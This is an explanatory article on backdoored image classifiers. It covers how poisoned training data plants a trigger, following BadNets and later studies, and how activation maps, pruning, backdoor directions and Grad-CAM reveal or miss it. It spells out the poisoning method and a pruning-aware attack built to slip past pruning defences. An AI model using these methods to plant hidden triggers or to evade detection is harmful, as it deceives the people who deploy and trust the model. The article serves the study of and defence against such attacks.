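# Explaining image backdoor attacks with activation maps and Grad-CAM, and the limits of the approach

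## What is a backdoored image classifier, and what would count as explaining it?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier works normally unless the picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the classifier returns the target label, which an attacker chose in advance. The attacker plants this behaviour during training, usually by tampering with the training images. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the first attack of this kind to a team at New York University. In *BadNets*, that team (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019) trained a road-sign recogniser that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carries a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note.

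Researchers have since tried to show how such a model recognises its trigger, often with heat maps laid over the image or plots of activity inside the network. How much these pictures explain depends on how the network gets from pixels to a label and on what one wants to know.

### From pixels to a label

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, the dominant design for image tasks from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers have since become the dominant design, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025). *Image Classification with CNNs* includes a small example of how a convolutional network works. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A filter is a much smaller block of weights, say 5 × 5 × 3. The network lays the filter over one patch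 of the image, multiplies each of the filter's 75 weights by the number beneath it, and adds the products and a constant to get a single number. Roughly speaking, that number is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. Sliding the filter across the whole image gives a 28 × 28 grid of such numbers. A function then usually sets the negative ones to zero. The resulting numbers are called activations, and the grid is called a feature map.

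A convolutional layer holds many filters, and each one produces its own feature map, or channel, so six filters give six channels. Each filter in the next layer spans all six channels, so it can respond to combinations, such as an edge next to a particular colour. Researchers also use the terms "unit" and "neuron", not always consistently, but removing a unit from a convolutional layer generally means removing one whole channel.

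First-layer filters tend to pick out edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. One reason is that each further 5 × 5 convolution widens the region of the image that an activation depends on, from 5 pixels across to 9, then 13. Pooling layers make this region grow faster by shrinking the feature map, for example by keeping only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block. In the road-sign network, an early filter might respond to any patch of yellow and a late one to a yellow square on a sign. Feature maps in later layers still preserve position at least coarsely, so if the sticker moves to the right, the activations it produces also move to the right.

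After the last convolutional layer, fully connected layers typically combine the activations from all positions into one score per class. A final function turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. People trying to explain these models often focus on the last convolutional layer because it contains the most complex features that still have a location in the image.

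In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured what such a layer contains. They took a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene and compared the regions where each unit was most active with the regions occupied by 1,825 visual concepts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit located airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "hangar" and "runway". If a network can develop an airplane detector because airplanes help to predict the label, it is unsurprising that it can develop a sticker detector for the same reason.

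(The road-sign system has one step more than a plain classifier. It first proposes boxes that may contain a sign, then assigns each box to stop, speed limit, warning or no sign at all. For the backdoor it is the second step that matters.)

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

To poison the data, the attacker takes some training images, pastes the trigger onto them and changes their labels to the target label. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write the pasting as

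$$x' = (1 - M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta,$$

where x is the clean image, Δ holds the pixels of the trigger, and the mask M is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The result x′ is the triggered image. Training then proceeds as usual. It adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers depart from the labels. With n clean images and m poisoned ones, the quantity to minimise is

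$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(F(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(F(x'_j), y_t),$$

where F is the model, y<sub>i</sub> a correct label and y<sub>t</sub> the target label. The clean images push the weights towards ordinary competence, and the poisoned ones push them towards answering "speed limit" when the sticker is there. Both sums can be small at once, because ordinary photographs of stop signs hardly ever include a yellow square in that spot. The network also needs room to store the extra rule. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, take the success of these attacks as a sign that networks have learning capacity to spare.

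The attacker supplies examples, and the training procedure finds weights that fit them. Nobody writes the rule down, so even the attacker does not know which filters ended up detecting the sticker. An explanation has to supply that information.

The backdoor does little damage to ordinary performance. The road-sign network with the yellow-square backdoor got 89.3% of clean signs right on average, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, so a user who tests it on ordinary photographs has little reason to suspect it. Gu and colleagues report that this average combines a fall in accuracy on clean speed limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, with a rise on warning signs. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, tested four network designs on three image collections, with between 0.5% and 2% of the training images poisoned. Clean accuracy nearly always fell by less than one percentage point,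 and in the worst combination it fell by about two.

Whether the model learns the backdoor is much less certain. In one experimental setting, enlarging a square trigger from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height raised the attack's success rate from 40% to more than 90%.

"Success" here has a definite meaning. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives the usual formula,

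$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in D_{nt} : f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|D_{nt}|},$$

in which T adds the trigger, f is the model and D<sub>nt</sub> contains only test images from classes other than the target. The restriction matters. A speed limit sign with a sticker that the model labels "speed limit" is a correct answer, and counting it would flatter the attack. For the stop signs with a yellow square the rate was 90.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure is the model's probability for one photograph, so it should not be read as a success rate.

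A backdoored model's score on this measure should be compared with that of an honestly trained model on the same triggered images, rather than with zero, because an honestly trained model also gets some of them wrong. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a model trained on entirely correct labels classified 6.1% of the triggered dogs as "cat" and 0.1% of the triggered trucks as "deer" through ordinary confusion. A sticker can also cause errors by covering part of a sign. The honestly trained road-sign network lost eight points of accuracy when yellow squares were present.

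### Where, which units, and what causes the output

"How does the model recognise the trigger?" can be a question about the image, the network or cause. The first is where in the picture the evidence for "speed limit" is. The second is which units carry the information that a sticker is present. The third is whether the output would change if those pixels or units were different. People easily confuse these questions, so an answer to one can look like an answer to all three.

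Heat maps show which regions of an image count towards a class. Grad-CAM, the most common method in this literature, weights each feature map by its average gradient for a chosen class and adds the weighted maps together to give a coarse heat map. If the heat map for "speed limit" is bright over the sticker and dark elsewhere, Grad-CAM has located the evidence correctly, but it has not shown whether the colour, the square outline or the contrast with the sign mattered. Because Grad-CAM adds the feature maps together, the heat map also doesn't show which of them contributed.

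Averaged activations help identify *which units* respond to a trigger. The experimenter runs many clean images and many triggered images through the network, averages each unit's activation over each set, and compares the two. A unit that is barely active on clean signs and strongly active on stickered ones is a candidate sticker detector, and Gu and colleagues found such units in the last convolutional layer of their road-sign network. The comparison reveals little about location when signs appear at different places and sizes across photographs, because averaging blurs the positions together. If the trigger is in the same corner of every image, the averages could still show roughly where it is.

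Neither picture establishes what causes the output. A unit that responds reliably to yellow squares would stand out in the activation plot even if later layers gave it almost no weight, and it would then have almost nothing to do with the wrong label. Bau and colleagues raise the same worry about a unit that is active on trees, which might reflect a spurious correlation or might be part of how the network reaches its answer. Grad-CAM gives somewhat better evidence about causes, because a gradient measures how a class score responds to a tiny change in an activation. But removing a sticker is a larger change, and the map doesn't show what the model does once the sticker is gone.

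Finding the cause of a model's output requires changing something and running the model again, which is easy to do with pixels. Lin and colleagues restore the original pixels in the region that a heat map highlights and check whether the correct label returns. If it does, the wrong answer depended on something in that region.

The equivalent test for units is to force their output to zero. Bau and colleagues did this for the class "ski resort" in their scene network. The intact network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Silencing the four most important of the 512 units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced this to 64.0%, and silencing the top twenty reduced it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 scene classes barely changed. When they instead silenced the other 492 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. These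 results show that the twenty units were necessary for recognizing ski resorts and nearly sufficient by themselves, neither of which an activation plot can show.

Similar tests on backdoors give less clear results. Liu and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on clean images, and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. In a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 0%. In a road-sign network where the sticker led to any wrong label, it fell from 98% to 35%. This is good evidence that the backdoor depended on units with little role in ordinary recognition. It is weaker evidence about which units those were, because across their experiments the backdoor collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units were removed.

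Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. They started from the same kind of comparison as the activation plots, subtracting the activations for each clean image from those for the same image with the trigger added, then averaging the differences. Because a feature in a transformer need not correspond to a single unit, they treated the whole list of average differences as one direction and intervened on it. Across 33 backdoored models, adding the direction to the activations of clean images caused 93.7% of them to be classified as the target label. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images restored the correct label only 53.8% of the time. Removing the direction from the models' weights cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, although one type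 of attack still worked on one dataset. These interventions showed that the direction was a cause of the backdoor behaviour in nearly all of these models, which comparing activations alone could not establish.

### Why a backdoor makes a good test case

Explanation methods are hard to judge because nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses to classify an ordinary photograph. A heat map that highlights the harvester in a picture labelled "harvester" looks right because a person would point to the harvester, but the network may be relying on something else.

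A backdoor provides a known correct answer against which to check a heat map. The experimenter chose the pattern, knows which pixels it covers, and has the same image with and without it. If changing only those pixels flips the label, they caused the flip, whatever a heat map shows. Lin and colleagues describe a model that labels any image "tench", a kind of fish, when a yellow square is in the corner. The heat map correctly highlighted the harvester in a clean photograph, but in the triggered version it highlighted some hay and missed the square, which any human viewer would notice immediately. Someone who didn't know about the trigger might have tried to explain the label by the hay. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also uses backdoors to provide known answers for testing explanations.

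The experimenter knows which pattern went into the training images, but may not know exactly what the network learned from it. A model trained on a yellow square could come to depend on one edge of it, or on a certain amount of yellow. Lin and colleagues show a case in which restoring only part of the trigger region was enough to undo the wrong label. A heat map that covers half the trigger might therefore be a fair account of what the model relies on, even though it misses the rest of the pattern.

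Researchers who study a backdoor in the laboratory know the trigger in advance. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model has no triggered images to compare with clean ones and doesn't know what square to look for on the heat map. Karayalçin and colleagues say their method is not meant as a defence, because knowing the trigger beforehand is unrealistic.

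## What do averaged last-layer activations reveal?

Comparing averaged activations usually means taking a difference of means: each unit's average over the triggered images minus its average over the clean ones. For unit c and N pairs of images,

$$d_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_c(x'_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_c(x_i),$$

where x<sub>i</sub> is a clean image, x′<sub>i</sub> is the same image with the trigger, and a<sub>c</sub> is the unit's activation averaged over every position in its feature map. (An experimenter can skip that last averaging and keep the positions, which gives a small grid of differences for each unit.) Unlike Grad-CAM's weights, these differences do not depend on a chosen class.

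Suppose the last convolutional layer has only three units and the experimenter has four photographs of stop signs. Here are some invented activations:

| Unit | Four clean images | Mean | Same images with a sticker | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5, 7, 6 | 6 | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 8, 9, 7, 8 | 8 | +8 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 8, 0, 8, 0 | 4 | 0 |

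Unit B is the obvious candidate for a sticker detector. Unit A might respond to red octagons, with its activation dropping slightly because the sticker covers part of the sign. The sticker changed Unit C's activation by 4 in every photograph, but it rose twice and fell twice, so the average stayed the same. Because changes can cancel in this way, a difference of zero is poor evidence that a unit ignores the trigger, though a large difference is good evidence that it responds.

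The comparison also assumes that unit B represents the same feature in every image. This assumption is safe for a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every image, but much less safe for graphs.

### The backdoor units in BadNets

Gu and colleagues began with a simpler model than their road-sign network. It recognised handwritten digits and had 16 filters in its first layer. They made one version with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger and another with a small pattern of bright pixels there. That corner is dark in every clean image. They trained both versions to label a triggered digit as the next digit up, and the attack worked on more than 99% of triggered images.

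When they drew the first-layer filters as small pictures, some filters in each version appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. They judged this by eye and did not report testing the effect of removing those filters. The case was also easy because the trigger had the same size and position in every image, so one small filter could match it directly.

Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the road-sign network. They suggest that, because signs and their stickers appear in photographs at many sizes and angles, the network builds up its sticker detector over several layers, from edges and patches of colour to the whole shape. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

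The averaged activations come from conv5, the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network with a slightly different backdoor, in which training images with a yellow square carried a random wrong label instead of always "speed limit". The network classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly but only 1.3% of triggered ones. Gu and colleagues plotted the average activations for clean signs, those for triggered signs, and the difference. They reported three distinct groups of units that were active "if and only if" the trigger was present, and said the trigger did not affect the other units. The second claim is probably too strong, because the colour scale of the difference plot goes down to about −20, so some units seem to have been less active on average when the trigger was present.

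Each cell in these plots could represent a channel, with its activation averaged over positions, or a position in the image, with its activation averaged over channels. The caption and text don't specify which. If the cells were positions, the three groups would be three places where the layer became more active, and the plots would not identify any units.

The cells are probably channels, of which conv5 has 256. Gu and colleagues next multiplied the input weights of the units in the three groups. This fits channels better than positions, because all positions in a channel share one filter, and the weights at one position can't be changed without changing the others. The word "groups" fits channels less well, because channels have no natural order and there is no reason for neighbouring ones to activate together.

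### Retraining and strengthening the units

Gu and colleagues then imagined a user who downloads the US network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user freezes the convolutional layers and retrains the fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The same conv5 units still fired when a sticker was present, as one would expect with those layers frozen. The new plot also shows that Swedish signs without a sticker did not activate these units.

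The network adapted from the backdoored US model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger sticker. A network adapted in the same way from a US model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The sticker therefore lowered accuracy by about 13 points in the backdoored network and by under three in the other.

The sticker still causes errors even though the new fully connected layers were trained only on images without it. Liu and colleagues remark that gradient descent changes only the weights of units that are active on at least one training image, which may explain these errors. If the sticker units were inactive throughout the retraining, the new weights leading out of them probably stayed close to their random starting values. A sticker would then add something like noise to the class scores.

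Gu and colleagues tested whether the conv5 units affect the output by multiplying the weights leading into them by a factor k and repeating the Swedish retraining for each value of k. If the sticker affects the output through these units, amplifying them should reduce accuracy on triggered signs more than on clean ones.

| Factor k | Clean accuracy (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
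| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

It did. Between k = 1 and k = 20, accuracy fell by 16.5 points on triggered signs and by 6.6 on clean ones. (The text of *BadNets* describes the result at k = 20 as a 3% drop on clean images in return for a drop of more than 25% on triggered ones. The second figure fits a comparison with the honest network's 70.2%. The first fits neither network, since clean accuracy at k = 20 is also 4.4 points below the honest network's.)

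Multiplying an activation of zero changes nothing, so the fall in clean accuracy means that either some clean signs already activated these units a little or the larger weights pushed the units over their firing threshold. Beyond k = 50, the gap hardly grows, and most of the further damage affects clean and triggered signs alike.

The test would be more convincing with a control, such as amplifying randomly chosen units, but Gu and colleagues do not report one. They also amplified the units in the adapted network, which does not establish whether the original network's wrong labels depended on them. Testing that would require silencing the units in the original network and checking whether the backdoor stopped working.

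### Pruning units that are silent on clean images

Liu and colleagues came close to doing this in their pruning experiments, although they were looking for a defence. Before pruning, they repeated the activation plot on the face recogniser with the sunglasses trigger and again found units that were active only when the trigger was present. A defender without triggered images cannot compute a difference of means, but if backdoor units are inactive on clean images, as they appear to be in the plots, the defender can look for them using clean images alone.

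They also pruned a speech recogniser, in addition to the face and road-sign networks, and its attack success rate fell from 77% to 13%. In each network, removing the units least active on clean inputs first had effects in roughly three phases. The first units removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them had no effect. The next units responded only to the trigger, and the attack began to fail as they were removed. The last units were needed for ordinary recognition, so removing them reduced clean accuracy. The long first phase helps to explain why the backdoor survived until pruning had removed more than two thirds of the layer. It also means that a low average activation on clean images does not by itself mark a unit as part of the backdoor, since most units with low averages did not contribute to it.

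An attacker can get round pruning with what Liu and colleagues call a pruning-aware attack. The attacker trains a network on clean data, removes its quiet units, and trains what remains on poisoned data. The attacker then puts the removed units back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay silent. A defender who prunes the quiet units removes these decoys first. In a face recogniser trained this way, about 84% of the last-layer units were silent on both clean and backdoored images, and the rest handled both faces and sunglasses. In the speech recogniser, cutting the attack's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% under the ordinary attack.

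An activation plot of such a network shows no units reserved for the trigger. The difference of means might still reveal some effect of the trigger, because a backdoor can work through how strongly a unit fires, as Liu and colleagues note. *BadNets* shows a few units that fire only when the sticker is present, but a network can implement a backdoor in other ways.

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to retrain the network briefly on clean data after pruning. This reduced the success rate of the ordinary road-sign attack from 99% to 29%, and that of the pruning-aware version from 90% to 37%.

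Shared units can also arise without any special effort by the attacker. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks on spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. The attacker alters training examples but leaves their labels correct. Pruning the units that fired least on clean inputs, with a loss of up to four points in clean accuracy allowed, left attack success unchanged in three of the cases tested. In the others, attack success fell by at most 28 points, but results varied so much between runs that the drop may mean little. The paper suggests that the network learned the trigger with units it already used for clean inputs.

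Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, looked for shared units directly. They took a backdoored ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, removed its filters one at a time, and measured how much each removal raised the loss on clean images and on triggered images with the attacker's label. Removing some filters raised both losses, so a defender cannot remove those filters without damaging ordinary recognition. A defender also cannot predict the effect of removing many filters together by adding up their individual effects.

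Later pruning methods therefore rely less on average activation. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), the defender disturbs the network's units, choosing the disturbances that cause the most errors on clean images. The right disturbance activates a backdoor unit without the trigger, and the network shows its backdoor behaviour. Units that are especially sensitive to these disturbances become candidates for removal. Like the original pruning method, this needs only clean images, but it tests a unit's effect on the output rather than its average activation.

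### From single units to one direction

The other way to develop the idea is to keep the difference of means but treat the whole list of differences as one direction, as Karayalçin and colleagues did with vision transformers. Such a network cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch, plus one extra list from which it reads the final label. Each layer adds something to these lists. The researchers computed a direction at every layer and chose one of them, r, for each model. To remove it from the model they changed every weight matrix W that adds to the lists:

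$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^{\top}W,$$

with r scaled to length one. The second term is the part of the matrix's output that points along r. After the subtraction none of these matrices can add anything in that direction, so if the backdoor depends on it, the backdoor should stop working.

All the models used ViT-B/16, a standard design with 12 layers and image patches 16 pixels across. They came from a public collection of backdoored models and covered seven attacks, with triggers ranging from a fixed patch to a faint warping of the whole image. Karayalçin and colleagues averaged their results over the 33 models in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time.

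| Training images | Models | Attack success before → after (%) | Clean accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 → 0.3 | 95.4 → 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 → 15.9 | 78.6 → 78.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 → 1.3 | 70.7 → 70.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 → 6.7 | 82.8 → 82.0 |

The overall success rate of 6.7% after the removal is a little misleading, since hardly any model was near it. Every attack fell below 5% except Blended, which mixes a fixed picture faintly into the whole image. With 5% of the CIFAR-100 training images poisoned, Blended still succeeded 53.9% of the time.

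Disabling the attack did not always restore the correct label. Afterwards, the models labelled 64.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 82.0% of clean ones. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger, which still distorts the image.

These results do not show that the network contains a single detector. In the early layers, a fixed patch or picture seems to produce different features in different parts of the image, and the "one direction" is a long list that includes all of them. The average is also a poor summary when the trigger changes from image to image. For those attacks, adding the average difference to a clean image's early-layer activations did not reproduce the trigger's full effect. Unit C in the invented example has the same problem on a smaller scale.

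A similar subtraction works in convolutional networks. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) estimated the direction from 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, then subtracted it as the network processed a triggered image, without changing the weights. They tested seven attacks on each of three combinations of network and dataset, 21 cases in all, and tried the subtraction at five depths. At the best depth, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in ten of the 21 cases. The worst result, for a trigger that varies with the image, was 84.1%, against a clean accuracy of 97.5%.

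Intervening at the last of the five depths worked best in only three cases, all of them with that same varying trigger. For a *BadNets*-style patch on CIFAR-10, subtracting the direction at the second depth raised accuracy on triggered images from 5.3% to 91.7%, but subtracting it at the last depth raised accuracy to only 78.6%. For the Blended attack on the same network, accuracy reached 93.0% with subtraction at the first depth and 50.6% at the last. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that by the later layers the network has already discarded image content it needs for the correct label. The last layer may therefore still help detect a trigger, even though it is often too late to undo the trigger's effect there.

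## How does Grad-CAM compute a heat map?

Grad-CAM works on one image at a time and keeps the positions of the activations, so its result can be laid over the image as a heat map. A difference of means needs many images and usually discards those positions. Grad-CAM is based on an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which mainly changes the order of a sum.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed CAM for networks that end in a particular way. The network averages each feature map of the last convolutional layer down to one number, and a single fully connected layer turns these averages into class scores. Leaving aside a constant, the score for class c is

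$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \right).$$

Here A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the activation in row i and column j of feature map k (the k is a label, not a power), Z is the number of positions in a map, and w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> is the weight that connects map k to class c. The bracket on the right gives one number for each position, and together these numbers form the CAM heat map. Their average is the class score, so the map divides the score exactly among the positions. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

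CAM works only if the averaging comes directly before the output layer, but many networks have several fully connected layers there instead. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the ends of three well-known networks and trained them further on 1.3 million images, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two points. A bigger problem for anyone studying a backdoor is that further training can weaken it, as Liu and colleagues found when they retrained pruned networks. The heat map would then come from a different model than the suspicious one.

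### From output weights to gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by taking the weights from gradients, which requires no change to the network and no retraining. The user picks an image, a convolutional layer and a class c. The network processes the image as usual, giving the feature maps A<sup>k</sup> and the score y<sup>c</sup>. A backward pass, like the one used in training, then gives the gradient of the score with respect to every activation in the layer, or how fast the score changes as that activation rises. Averaging the gradients over all positions gives one weight for each feature map:

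$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with a function called ReLU setting negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right).$$

L<sup>c</sup> has the same height and width as the feature maps, which are 14 × 14 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a common network. Software then enlarges L<sup>c</sup> to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells.

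In a network that CAM can handle, α is w divided by Z, so the two methods give the same map up to a constant factor before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. In other networks, the gradient can vary across positions. Grad-CAM still uses a single weight for each feature map, so it can highlight regions that the model does not use, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) show in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*.

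### A worked example with two feature maps

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps, each with only four cells. The first responds to the object in the picture and the second to the trigger:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their means are 1.5 and 1.25. The network computes two class scores from these means:

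- target label: −1 × 1.5 + 4 × 1.25 = 3.5
- true label: 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

The target label has the higher score, so the backdoor works.

Each cell counts for a quarter of its map's mean. Raising any cell of A<sup>1</sup> by one therefore lowers the target score by 0.25, and raising any cell of A<sup>2</sup> by one raises it by 1. These are the weights, and the heat map for the target label is

$$\text{ReLU}\left(-0.25\,A^1 + 1\,A^2\right) = \text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

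For the true label the weights are 0.375 and 0, which gives

$$\text{ReLU}\left(0.375\,A^1\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first map highlights only the trigger and the second only the object. We can check the first map by setting A<sup>2</sup> to zero. This lowers the target score by 5, to −1.5, and leaves the true-label score at 2.25, so the model predicts the true label again. The drop of 5 equals the value in the trigger's cell.

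The match is exact because these scores are plain weighted sums, which is not the case in most networks. Suppose that increases in mean(A<sup>2</sup>) above 1 did not raise the target score. The target score would be 2.5, still the highest, but a slight change in A<sup>2</sup> would no longer affect it. The gradient would be zero and the target heat map would be blank, although removing the trigger would still restore the true label.

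Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a direct test of this kind, covering one patch of a photograph at a time and recording how the score changed. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the regions. The best of the earlier methods they tried reached 0.220. Grad-CAM was therefore an improvement, but it still only loosely predicted how covering part of an image would change the score.

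Dropping the negative values also hides evidence against the target label. In the example, the −1 and −0.5 mean that the object counts against that label, and removing the object would raise the target score from 3.5 to 5. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest showing such regions in a separate map, made by reversing the sign of the gradients. They use ReLU on the grounds that negative regions probably belong to other classes. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, they got 59.65% wrong with ReLU and 74.98% without it. This is a good argument for using ReLU to find objects, but a weaker one for using it to explain a decision.

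### Choices that change the picture

Grad-CAM can produce different maps for the same model and image, most obviously because the user chooses which class to explain. In the example, the true-label map is the same with or without the trigger, because the true-label score doesn't depend on A<sup>2</sup>. A researcher who explains the true label would therefore see a sensible map of the object even while the attack was succeeding. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, notes that earlier studies often explained the true label or used only images that the model classified correctly. Cai explains the predicted label instead, in order to understand wrong predictions too. When an attack succeeds, the predicted label differs between the clean and triggered images, so their predicted-label maps differ in both the image and the class being explained.

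Colour scaling matters just as much, because software usually stretches each map to fill the whole colour range. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, subtracts each map's smallest value and then divides by its largest. In the example, the trigger's 5 and the object's 1.5 both become 1, so equal brightness in two maps does not mean equal influence.

Scaling can also make a clean image look triggered. Suppose the clean version of the picture has a stray activation of 0.1 where the trigger would go. The target score is then −1.4, far below the true label's 2.25, and the target heat map contains a single value of 0.1. After scaling, that value becomes 1, and the picture is identical to the one for the triggered image. A comparison between clean and triggered heat maps therefore needs a common scale, or at least the unscaled maximum of each map. (Colours can also run the other way. By default,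 MONAI, a library for medical images, assigns 0 to the largest value and 1 to the smallest.)

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a real network assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10<sup>−20</sup>, yet the Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still located both animals. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the method is robust. The result also means that a clear heat map for a class is not evidence that the model gave that class a high probability.

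Those maps were possible because Grad-CAM, as its inventors define it, explains the raw class score, before the network's final function turns scores into probabilities. Some implementations explain the probability instead, according to Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. Cai works out how the two are related. If E<sup>c</sup> is the raw-score map for class c before the negative values go, and p<sup>c</sup> is the probability of that class, the probability map is

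$$E^c_{\text{prob}} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \left(E^c - E^k\right),$$

where k now runs over the other classes. The probability map thus shows what favours class c over its rivals, while the raw-score map shows anything that raises the score of c. To see the difference, give the example a third feature map with a 6 in the bottom left cell, and let it add twice its mean, 3 points, to both scores. The probabilities do not change at all. The raw-score map for the target label now has a 3 in the bottom left as well as the 5 over the trigger, but in the probability map the subtraction cancels it. Lerma and Lucas point out that two trained networks can for this reason give identical probabilities and very different raw-score maps.

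A drawback of using probabilities is that the whole map fades when the model is nearly certain, because the p<sup>k</sup> of every rival class is then close to zero, and so is the sum. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that a network classified with a probability above 1 − 10<sup>−15</sup>. The raw-score map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not. A well-learned trigger can also push the target label close to certainty. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities but make an exception for Grad-CAM because of this problem. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* reports that methods of the CAM family tended to do better when they explained probabilities. Cai compromises by explaining the sum of the raw score and the logarithm of the probability. The choice remains unsettled, so a published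 heat map is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it explains.

### Layer and resolution

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but *Combi-CAM* (2026) notes that people typically apply it only to the last. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps got steadily worse in earlier layers, whose units respond to small local features. In a network with 200 layers, the maps located a cat and a dog correctly in the last group of layers and failed in earlier groups. These tests used whole animals, but a trigger may be only a small bright square. In the digit recogniser of *BadNets*, some first-layer filters seemed to match the trigger directly, so an early layer might have been a reasonable choice there.

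Earlier layers also have finer grids, and the last layer's grid is often very coarse. If it has 7 × 7 cells and the image is 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Even if Grad-CAM highlights only the right cell, a trigger of 20 × 20 pixels fills just 39% of the highlighted area. If the trigger sits where four cells meet and all four light up, it fills about 10%. In either case, the map cannot show the trigger's shape or which part of it the network relies on. The uncertainty is larger still because each activation depends on a region of the image wider than its own cell.

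Enlarging the map with bilinear interpolation smooths the blocks into a blob that looks more precise than it is. It also spreads the highlight into neighbouring cells. If a standard routine enlarges the example's target map to 4 × 4, values of up to 1.25 appear outside the trigger's quarter of the image, where the original map had only zeros.

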